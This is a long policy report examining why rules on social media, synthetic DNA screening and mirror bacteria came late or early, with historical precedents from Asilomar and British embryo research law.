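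In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The research relied on teenagers' own impressions, so it is weak evidence of what Instagram did to them, though it is better evidence that the company knew there might be a problem.

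Outside the United States, broad rules followed within a few years. Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and to minors. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16.

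The lag depends heavily on which event counts as the first credible warning. The table also measures it from October 2012, when Facebook announced its billionth user.

| Harm | Warning | Binding rule | Lag from warning | Lag from October 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data, United States | FTC asks for a law, May 2000 | No general federal law by December 2026 | More than 26 years | More than 14 years |
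| Political manipulation, European Union | Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | Digital Services Act, August 2023 | 5 years 5 months | 10 years 10 months |
| Harm to teenagers' mental health, Australia | Paediatricians' report, March 2011 | Minimum age, December 2025 | 14 years 9 months | 13 years 2 months |
| The same | Facebook's internal research, September 2021 | Minimum age, December 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 13 years 2 months |

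The paediatricians' report, from the American Academy of Pediatrics, warned of "Facebook depression" on the basis of rather thin research. If that warning was credible, Australia took almost 15 years to respond, but if good evidence arrived only in 2021, it responded fairly quickly.

Slow lawmaking accounts for part of the lag in Britain. The government published its plan for online safety in April 2019, and the duties to protect children took effect six years and three months later. At that pace, Britain would have had to start in the summer of 2006, before the public could join Facebook, to have rules in force when Facebook reached a billion users. Australia's parliament passed a minimum age for social media about a week after the government introduced the bill, and gave the platforms a year to prepare. A legislature can therefore act quickly once it has decided to, at least when the rule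 is simple.

### American bills and trials at the end of 2026

Congress has acted on narrow harms. In 2018 it removed Section 230's protection from websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. A 2025 law requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if they were published without the consent of the person shown. Congress has not passed a general privacy law or imposed a general duty to protect minors on social media.

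The Kids Online Safety Act, which would create such a duty, has come close to becoming law more than once. In July 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who co-wrote the bill, said that Congress had been debating internet safeguards "for decades" and had held dozens of hearings (Congressional Record, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024). The Senate passed the bill the same day by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it.

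In June 2026 the House passed its own kids online safety package by 267 votes to 117. It left out the duty of care that senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August the Senate's commerce committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). That bill would require companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, and the chambers mainly disagree about this requirement, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026).

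They had not settled the matter by autumn. In October one House member still hoped to add a national minimum age to a compromise, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Senators were also trying to use the annual defence bill to pass a narrower measure. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). The measure's sponsors introduced a companion bill in November to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration.

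Juries reached decisions sooner than Congress did. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta (Facebook's parent company) and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over the products' design instead of the posts on them.

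The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, disputing the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of people have brought similar claims. If the verdict survives, the threat of damages could lead the companies to change their products even without a new law.

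### How strong is the evidence of harm to teenagers?

Researchers still disagree about whether social media has made teenagers' mental health worse, and if so by how much. In US government surveys, the share of high school girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. Smartphones and social media spread during the same years, but so did other possible causes, and the 2021 survey took place during the pandemic.

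Many studies compare teenagers who use social media a lot with those who use it less. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same surveys and found a much stronger relationship. They separated social media from television and other screens, mental health from general well-being, and girls from boys. For girls, the correlation between social media use and poor mental health was up to roughly 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in their mental health. The separate figure for social media is more relevant, because the laws concern social media and nobody proposes to keep teenagers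 away from television. But the correlation can't show which came first, since unhappy girls may spend more time online.

Studies that can separate cause from effect have produced very similar estimates, but the two sides interpret them differently. The studies measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

| Study | Method | Effect on mental health or well-being |
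|---|---|---|
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) | Compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, from 2004 to 2006 | Worse by 0.085 |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks | Better by 0.09 |
| Ferguson (2024) | Combined 27 experiments, mostly on cutting back | Better by 0.09, but not distinguishable from zero |

An effect of 0.09 would move an average person past about 4% of the population. Even a small change in the average can matter for people already close to serious illness. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of teenagers are depressed, a shift of 0.085 raises the share to about 11.6%. That would be about 400,000 more depressed teenagers among the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17. But these studies covered students and other adults, and the effect on a 13-year-old could be larger or smaller.

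Christopher Ferguson averaged the results of the experiments and concluded that they do not show harm. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed studies lasting weeks with much shorter ones, in which people may just have missed their phones. An experiment on individuals also can't measure what happens when a whole school moves its social life online, because a teenager who quits alone still has friends who are on their phones.

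Official bodies have also interpreted the evidence differently. The US Surgeon General said in 2023 that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for young people. Later that year, a committee of the National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population. The two statements are compatible, because evidence can be too weak to establish either safety or harm. It seems most likely that social media causes a small average harm, with larger effects on some girls, but this is far from settled.

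### What delayed the rules instead?

Free speech law and Section 230 explain much of the difference between the United States and other countries. Courts blocked the 1996 and 1998 laws and have since blocked several state laws on children's use of social media. Section 230 is a weaker explanation for the lack of legislation, since Congress wrote it and can change it. But it kept many lawsuits from reaching the stage where companies must hand over internal documents. Without it, legislators might have learned sooner of research like the studies Haugen disclosed.

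American law cannot explain why Europe and Australia waited. Neither has a First Amendment, and European law protected platforms from liability for users' posts only while they did not know the content was illegal. Yet Germany passed the first major European law aimed at social networks only in 2017, when Facebook had 2 billion users, and broader rules came years later. Before then, governments on three continents had different laws but a similarly good opinion of the technology, which is probably the best explanation for why they all delayed.

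Hopes for economic growth reinforced the reluctance to regulate. Cox warned in 1995 that regulation by the Federal Communications Commission would "freeze or at least slow down technology", and Muris worried about the cost of privacy rules in 2001. But growth could also be a reason to regulate. The FTC asked for a privacy law in 2000 partly because it thought nervous customers were staying away from online shops.

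Lobbying by social media companies came too late to explain the early choices. Facebook spent about $200,000 on federal lobbying in 2009, nearly $4 million in 2012, about $20 million in 2021 and more than $24 million in 2024, according to its disclosures. Telephone, cable and broadcasting companies spent heavily while Congress was writing the 1996 act, but they were mainly fighting over each other's markets. A study by Common Cause, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $39.6 million in political contributions from these companies from 1985 to 1994. Representative Marcy Kaptur put the study into the record.

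Lobbying is a more plausible cause of the delay since 2018. Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* blames the millions of dollars that members of Congress accept from technology companies. The spending totals show that the companies had the means to influence Congress, but they don't show which votes the money changed. When the Kids Online Safety Act stalled in the House in 2024, Republican leaders said they were worried about free speech, and civil liberties groups with no financial interest in Meta opposed the bill for the same reason.

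Doubts about the harm also don't explain the recent American delay well. Legislators who vote 91 to 3 for a bill are not waiting for better studies, but they still disagree about the remedy. On privacy, they have argued for years over whether individuals may sue and whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. On harmful content, according to CSIS, Democrats have mostly wanted platforms to remove more of it, while many Republicans think platforms remove too much. Knowing in 2004 when teenagers would be harmed would not have resolved any of these disputes.

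### Would earlier rules have made a better internet?

ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, opposes using social media as an argument for early AI rules. In its essay, it doubts that earlier regulation would have helped. It points out that people don't agree on what a better internet would look like, since some want platforms to remove more speech and others less. It argues that legislators, who still cannot agree on the right rules, could hardly have agreed 20 years ago, when they knew less. ITIF also warns of side effects, saying that a law against online sex trafficking may endanger sex workers and that checking users' ages creates privacy risks.

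Schneier on Security takes the opposite view and calls leaving social media unregulated the biggest mistake. It traces the harm to a business model in which advertising rewards companies for watching their users and holding their attention, and people find it hard to leave a network that all their friends are on. Some of its remedies, such as letting users take their data to a competitor and enforcing competition law, would not have required anyone to foresee depressed teenagers or election scandals, so they answer part of ITIF's objection.

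Europe provides a partial test of whether an earlier privacy law would have prevented the harm. In 1995, the year of the Cox–Wyden debate, the European Union adopted a general data protection law, broader than the one the FTC requested five years later. Facebook grew there anyway, and Cambridge Analytica may have obtained the data of up to 2.7 million people in the European Union. Britain's data regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed. A similar American law in 2001 would probably not have prevented the scandal unless it had carried much larger penalties. The European law did give regulators a basis for a stronger one, which has been in force since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

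The best example for ITIF's side is the American children's privacy law. Facebook complied by refusing accounts to anyone under 13, so children lied about their age. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55% of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and about three-quarters of those parents had helped set it up. Australia has tried to avoid this by requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to check ages, and platforms that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

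## Did expectations of slow progress leave synthetic biology with weak rules?

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. Unlike with social media, officials put their expectations for this field in writing. In December 2010, a commission advising President Obama said that scientists were still far from making truly new organisms and that it saw no reason for new federal regulations "at this time". Sixteen years later, American law still did not require every company selling made-to-order DNA to check what it was selling and to whom.

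The forecast helps to explain the commission's advice, but it explains much less about the weak rules on DNA sales. Those rules deal with something laboratories could already do in 2002, and an earlier group of government advisers had asked for mandatory checks in 2006.

### Made-to-order DNA

DNA carries the instructions that cells use to grow and reproduce, as a long sequence of four chemical units (A, C, G and T). An organism's complete set of these instructions is its genome. Genetic engineers have moved existing genes between species since the 1970s. Synthetic biologists also write sequences on a computer and have machines build the DNA from chemicals, a process called DNA synthesis. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA online from specialist companies, though some now make it on their own benchtop machines. They use it to develop vaccines, medicines, crops and fuels.

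The same service could help someone recreate a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that their leader, Eckard Wimmer, meant the work as a warning about terrorism. Checks on DNA orders could never be a complete defence, because buying DNA is only the first step in a long and difficult process and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. But a company that fills an order turns a computer file into physical material, and many researchers consider this the best point to stop misuse.

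In what the industry calls screening, a company compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and confirms that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the DNA.

### What the biosecurity board advised in 2006

Congress first legislated on synthetic viruses while the danger still looked remote. In December 2004 it made unauthorised production of the smallpox virus a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Experts thought that building the virus from synthetic DNA would be very difficult, but legislators anticipated that it might become easier. They defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably also covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they might help commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

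Some companies already screened orders voluntarily, but others did not. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to have a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment, 78 of the virus's roughly 185,000 letters of DNA, was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government on research that could be misused, was studying the same problem. Its members unanimously backed a report on synthetic genomes that October, according to NSABB (2006), and released it in December. They recommended common screening standards that companies would have to follow. They also wanted the government to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that complied, and they asked Congress to repeal the smallpox law.

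The board wanted more flexible oversight because the science was changing quickly, and it did not expect progress to be slow. Its main difficulty was that scientists did not agree on which sequences should count as dangerous or how to compare orders with them.

An interagency group took up the report in 2007 and chose voluntary guidance instead. Its members thought guidance would be easier than a law to update as the science changed and would not require the government to set up a regulatory system. Epstein and colleagues mention no argument that misuse was too far off to matter. The group's reasons fit the pacing problem and the cost of regulation better than the timing explanation.

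The health department's guidance, published in October 2010, was the first from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Voluntary guidance may have been easier to change than a law, but the department did not update it until 2023, by which time technology had made it outdated.

### "Prudent vigilance"

The bioethics commission was instead responding to an event in May 2010, when the J. Craig Venter Institute, a private American laboratory, announced that it had built a bacterial genome from chemicals and that the genome worked inside a cell of another species. Journalists around the world asked whether the scientists had created life. Obama gave the commission six months to advise him on the work and on later advances in the field.

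*New Directions* (2010), by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, makes 18 recommendations. It proposes "prudent vigilance", meaning that officials would keep assessing the benefits and risks as the field developed and limit the technology's use when necessary. It rejects both a moratorium and unlimited freedom for researchers. The commission's chair, Amy Gutmann, said it was also not asking for a new White House "czar", according to Scientific American's *US report sets ground rules for artificial life*.

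The commission argued that existing oversight was enough for now, and one of its reasons was clearly that it thought major advances were far off. It called the creation of life from chemicals alone "remote for the foreseeable future" and said scientists were "far from having the scientific and technical expertise" to make truly novel organisms. It also saw no serious risk of amateurs making them, and observed that many moral objections concerned "activities that the field is currently incapable of carrying out". These statements include no dates, but together they amount to a vague forecast of when such capabilities would arrive.

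The commission had other reasons too. It judged the current risks small and well managed, and it thought the government should impose "only as much oversight as is truly necessary". It also thought precise limits would suit emerging technologies badly because they were still changing, which is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma. And it feared that restrictions could stop researchers from developing safeguards. These arguments would have counted against new rules even if novel organisms had been only a few years away.

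The commission wrote that being "ahead of the emerging science" was a reason to set up regular reviews immediately, and it wanted the first results of several of them within 18 months. It said that if reviews found serious risks that nobody was managing, the government should consider mandatory measures for all researchers, whoever funded them.

This was a better plan for waiting than most governments have had, because it specified what officials should learn and what they might do in response. But the commission could only advise, so the plan's value depended on officials carrying out the reviews and acting on them.

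The biotechnology industry's main trade body welcomed the report, saying that federal policy should encourage the field (BIO (2010)). Darnovsky (2010), in *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology*, reported that 58 public interest groups had called the recommendations "deeply flawed" in a letter. Some critics complained that business as usual had won out over precaution.

### What scientists built after 2010

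The commission's forecast has been fairly accurate. In the 15 years after its report, nobody made a living cell from non-living chemicals alone. Scientists mostly rebuilt and edited the genomes of existing species, as the Venter Institute had done, but on a larger scale. In 2016 the institute produced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any known natural organism that can grow on its own. In 2019 a British team replaced the whole genome of another bacterium with about 4 million letters of synthetic DNA, compared with about 1.1 million in the institute's 2010 genome. An international group finished a synthetic version of the last of yeast's 16 chromosomes in January 2025.

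Artificial intelligence has since brought the design of new organisms closer. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. This falls short of what the commission thought remote, because the researchers used a known virus as a template and most biologists do not count viruses as organisms, but it came within 15 years of the commission's report.

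The commission also expected useful products, and the results have been mixed. In January 2020 developers began work on Covid-19 vaccines using a genome that Chinese scientists had published online, without waiting for a sample of the virus. Fuels from engineered microbes, however, have mostly remained too expensive to compete with oil.

The price of synthetic DNA fell from several dollars a letter in the early 2000s to roughly 50 cents in 2010 and less than 10 cents by 2020. But the main difficulty in making new organisms was working out how to assemble a genome and get it to function. The Venter Institute's project reportedly cost around $40 million, and most of the money went on this work. At 50 cents a letter, the DNA would have cost about $540,000. A forecaster who relied on the price of DNA would therefore have expected faster progress than there was.

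The commission's forecast about novel organisms was accurate, but it was a poor guide to regulating DNA sales. Screening is mainly meant to stop people from copying existing pathogens, and the poliovirus experiment had shown eight years before the commission reported that scientists could do this. Officials could therefore have accepted the whole forecast and still required companies to screen their orders.

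### From guidance to a condition of funding

Federal interest in screening grew quickly in the 2020s. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counted 3 federal actions from 2006 to 2018 and another 18 from 2022 onward. Their list includes letters, strategies and bills that never passed, so it is a better measure of attention than of regulation.

The Biden administration made the first attempt at a binding requirement in April 2024. Its framework would require researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that screened. The first stage was due to apply from 26 April 2025, and a stricter one from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But President Trump had already withdrawn the order behind the framework, which put its legal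 standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025, he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

The replacement arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes several ways in which it is stricter than the 2024 framework. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now test the screening systems, whereas the 2024 framework mostly let suppliers vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

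| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy, November 2026 | Anyone with federal funding for life-science research | Begins in phases; full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741, January 2026 | All companies that sell to American customers | Awaiting a vote |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
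| European Union | Proposed biotechnology act, December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Under negotiation; adoption expected in 2027 |

None of these three places yet has a general law in force that requires DNA companies to screen orders. Some older American laws are binding, including export controls and rules on possessing the most dangerous pathogens and some of their genes, but they do not require companies to check every order. The European proposal would go furthest, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

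The new American policy leaves out private laboratories, which carry out an estimated 25% of the country's research on human pathogens. Suppliers may screen everyone because they cannot easily run two systems, but those with only private customers have little reason to. In a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only within the United States, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

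In December 2006, the biosecurity board proposed tying federal funding to screening. The policy that does this will be in full force in October 2027, almost 21 years later.

### Why DNA companies asked for rules

Industry opposition does little to explain the delay, because the leading DNA companies have often wanted regulation. In the summer of 2006, seven of them formed a consortium to coordinate their screening and lobby for sensible rules. The founders wanted a sound system in place before anything bad happened, partly because they feared Congress would pass another law like the one on smallpox.

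They also had a commercial reason, because screening costs money and a company that screens may lose customers to one that does not. Computers can compare sequences cheaply, but an expert has to examine the doubtful matches and sometimes contact the customer. Suppose this takes $50 of an expert's time for a gene of 1,000 letters. The check then costs 10% of the gene's price at 50 cents a letter, but more than 60% at 8 cents a letter. As synthesis became cheaper, companies that screened therefore had more to gain from a rule requiring their competitors to screen too.

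The companies disagreed about how strict the rules should be. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster, cheaper method in which software alone would check orders against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep updating. A rival group of German companies wanted human experts to examine the matches. Critics said the automated method would miss too much, and GeneArt and DNA2.0 withdrew the proposal within months. That November, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose shared standards have guided much of the industry since.

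Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so their support for regulation is partly self-interested. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could protect established firms from new competitors. They suggest public technical standards and a market in outside screening services, so that a small supplier would not have to build its own system. DuPont's support for a worldwide limit on CFCs also suited its commercial interests. In both cases, the rules could still be worth having.

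By June 2026, calls for a law had spread well beyond the DNA industry. Executives from American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the Senate bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would require screening by everyone who sells to American customers and would have auditors test whether it worked. A similar bill is before the House. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

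By 2024, most large suppliers screened voluntarily, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that more than 80% of suppliers will check both orders and customers by 2030. This target implies that many do not yet do both.

If neither industry nor a belief that harm was far off delayed the rules, the most likely causes are the technical difficulty of defining a dangerous sequence, the government's preference for guidance, and a lack of urgency, since no attack with synthetic DNA had forced Congress to act. Legislators may have privately assumed that such an attack was far off, but the available records from 2006 and 2007 support the other causes.

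The recent burst of policy activity fits the timing explanation better. Officials had come to think that AI could soon help more people do dangerous work, and the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to prevent the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". But the Covid-19 pandemic had also shown how much damage a virus could do, so officials may have acted as much because they expected greater harm as because they expected it sooner.

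### The warning about mirror life

Scientists used the same belief in slow progress to argue for early action on mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural DNA is made from right-handed units and natural proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. Chemists can make small molecules of the opposite kind, and some are promising medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror organism, which would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

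In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might not attack them either. The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Unless strong evidence emerged that mirror bacteria would be safe, they recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating them and that funders not pay for it.

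Some signatories had an interest in continuing the research. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Craig Venter, whose institute's bacterium had prompted the 2010 commission, also signed.

Because mirror bacteria were still far off, banning them would disrupt little. No company sold them, no patient depended on them, and only a few laboratories had relevant skills. By contrast, governments that restricted CFCs had to deal with factories, customers and millions of refrigerators. Mirror bacteria might also be impossible to remove once released, so waiting for evidence of harm could mean acting too late. Arrow and Fisher's argument for preserving the valley applies here too, since scientists who hold back now can still change their minds.

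Scientists and funders responded quickly. Philanthropic foundations supported a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which helped bring researchers together in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the limits should be. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee, whose members are independent experts, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. These recommendations and voluntary commitments do not bind a laboratory that disagrees.

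Some critics argued for waiting because mirror organisms were still far off. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, doubted that the matter was urgent and compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has also stressed that a complete mirror organism is far off, and worries that alarm could damage useful research on mirror molecules. Others doubt that mirror bacteria would find enough food they could digest, or fear that publicity will interest people who want to cause harm.

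Ellington's comparison is weaker than it looks, because banning the transistor would have stopped computers as well as cybercrime, whereas the *Science* paper opposed only the creation of a mirror cell and explicitly defended research on mirror-image medicines. Zhu's concern is more serious, because the same tools could be used for both. Researchers disagree especially about whether to restrict work on a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. This mirror machinery could produce medicines cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

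The 2010 commission and the 2024 paper both described the organisms people feared as a long way off. The commission reviewed a whole field with expected benefits in medicine and energy, and it judged the known risks small. The 2024 paper assessed a single project with few unique benefits and a worst case that might be irreversible. These different views of the benefits and risks explain their advice better than their forecasts do.

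## Where did rules come before the harm, and did they work?

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024 had a well-known precedent. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, although the experiments had not yet harmed anyone. Rules for human embryos in Britain and for laser weapons that blind people also came before any harm. In 2015 scientists tried to prevent the birth of genetically edited babies in the same way, but three years later a scientist created such babies.

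An early rule counts as a success here if it meets three conditions:

- It came before wide use of the technology, or before the harm.
- It bound the people it had to bind.
- It changed what happened.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because the warning may have been a false alarm. The best evidence is usually that somebody gave up something they wanted to do and could have done. How much they gave up also matters, because a rule that required people to give up almost nothing may be a poor guide to regulating an established industry.

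### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in laboratory animals. The biologist Robert Pollack warned that the altered bacteria might spread a risk of cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Others soon found easier ways to join DNA and copy it in bacteria. By 1974 Berg was leading a National Academy of Sciences committee on the risks.

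In its letter, the committee asked scientists not to give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The pause would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards. The committee did not estimate when harm might occur. It feared that a single careless experiment could cause harm, but did not know whether such harm was possible.

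Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that all scientists observed the pause, although many disliked it. Both helped organise the response, so they are not neutral judges. But the pause was short, and few laboratories could do the work.

In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Of these, 83 came from American institutions, 51 came from abroad and 21 were journalists, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues). The participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

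| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking in the laboratory; lab coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Also no sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that produces sprays |
| Moderate | Also gloves; lower air pressure inside, so that air does not leak out; only organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
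| High | Also air locks, showers, and treatment of exhaust air and waste |

They wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. For the rest, protection would be strictest at the start and would change as people learned more about the risks. This plan for loosening the rules partly answers the usual objection to acting before the evidence is in.

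The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines. From 23 June 1976, the guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone working with its grants or contracts (NIH, 1976). *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies later adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Congress considered bills ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium, but none reached a vote in either house.

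Some cities went further than the NIH. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a citizens' board met twice a week in the autumn of 1976 to question scientists in public. The following February, the city council unanimously adopted stricter rules, including regular inspections. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser use this episode to argue that Asilomar was only a small part of a longer public process. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. It might have done so anyway, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are there, but the strict early rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

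The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. In January 1980 it eased the requirements for many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of bacteria, which about 80% of studies used. It exempted research with that strain in July 1981. Some scientists then wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Berg and Singer report that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995.

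The rules clearly changed what scientists did. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. It is much less clear that the rules prevented harm. Berg and Singer found no documented danger to public health after twenty years and millions of experiments. For ordinary experiments, the warning was largely a false alarm, though nobody could have known this in 1974. According to Distillations, when a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time but he did not know what he would do if he faced the choice again.

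Restraint required fairly little sacrifice. The technique had no practical applications yet, and the pause lasted about seven months. Scientists lost some time in a competitive field, but no company had to close a factory. Nearly all the scientists depended on a few public funders, so breaking the rules could end a career.

Critics later complained that the Asilomar organisers had ignored the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer reply that the omission was deliberate, partly for lack of time and partly because such applications were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". Their explanation directly links a distant forecast to a decision to wait, although they wrote it twenty years afterwards. The forecast was right about people, since the first babies with edited genes were not born until 2018. But the decision also meant that the best-known meeting on genetic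 engineering produced no rule on such applications.

### Human embryos in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. IVF creates embryos outside the body, where scientists could also study them. The government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on treatment and research. In 1984 she and most of her colleagues recommended allowing research under licence, but only for the first 14 days after fertilisation. Three of the 16 members opposed any research on embryos.

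The committee chose 14 days because a structure called the primitive streak appears at about that time. It marks where the body will form, and after it appears the embryo rarely splits into twins. People who disagreed about the moral status of an embryo could still agree on a time limit, and an inspector could check whether it was followed.

Parliament took six years to pass a law on embryo research. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have effectively banned the research, but its opponents blocked it by using up the time available for debate. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme that year, and scientists campaigned to show that research could help families avoid inherited diseases. In April 1990, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. It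 also created an independent authority to license clinics and research, and by law its chair cannot be a scientist working in the field.

The licensing of IVF treatment came late, after British clinics had been offering it for about a decade, but the 14-day limit on embryo research came long before anybody could reach it. In the 1980s, researchers could keep human embryos alive for only about a week. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in New York, kept them alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. The American team was following professional guidelines, since no federal law imposed a limit.

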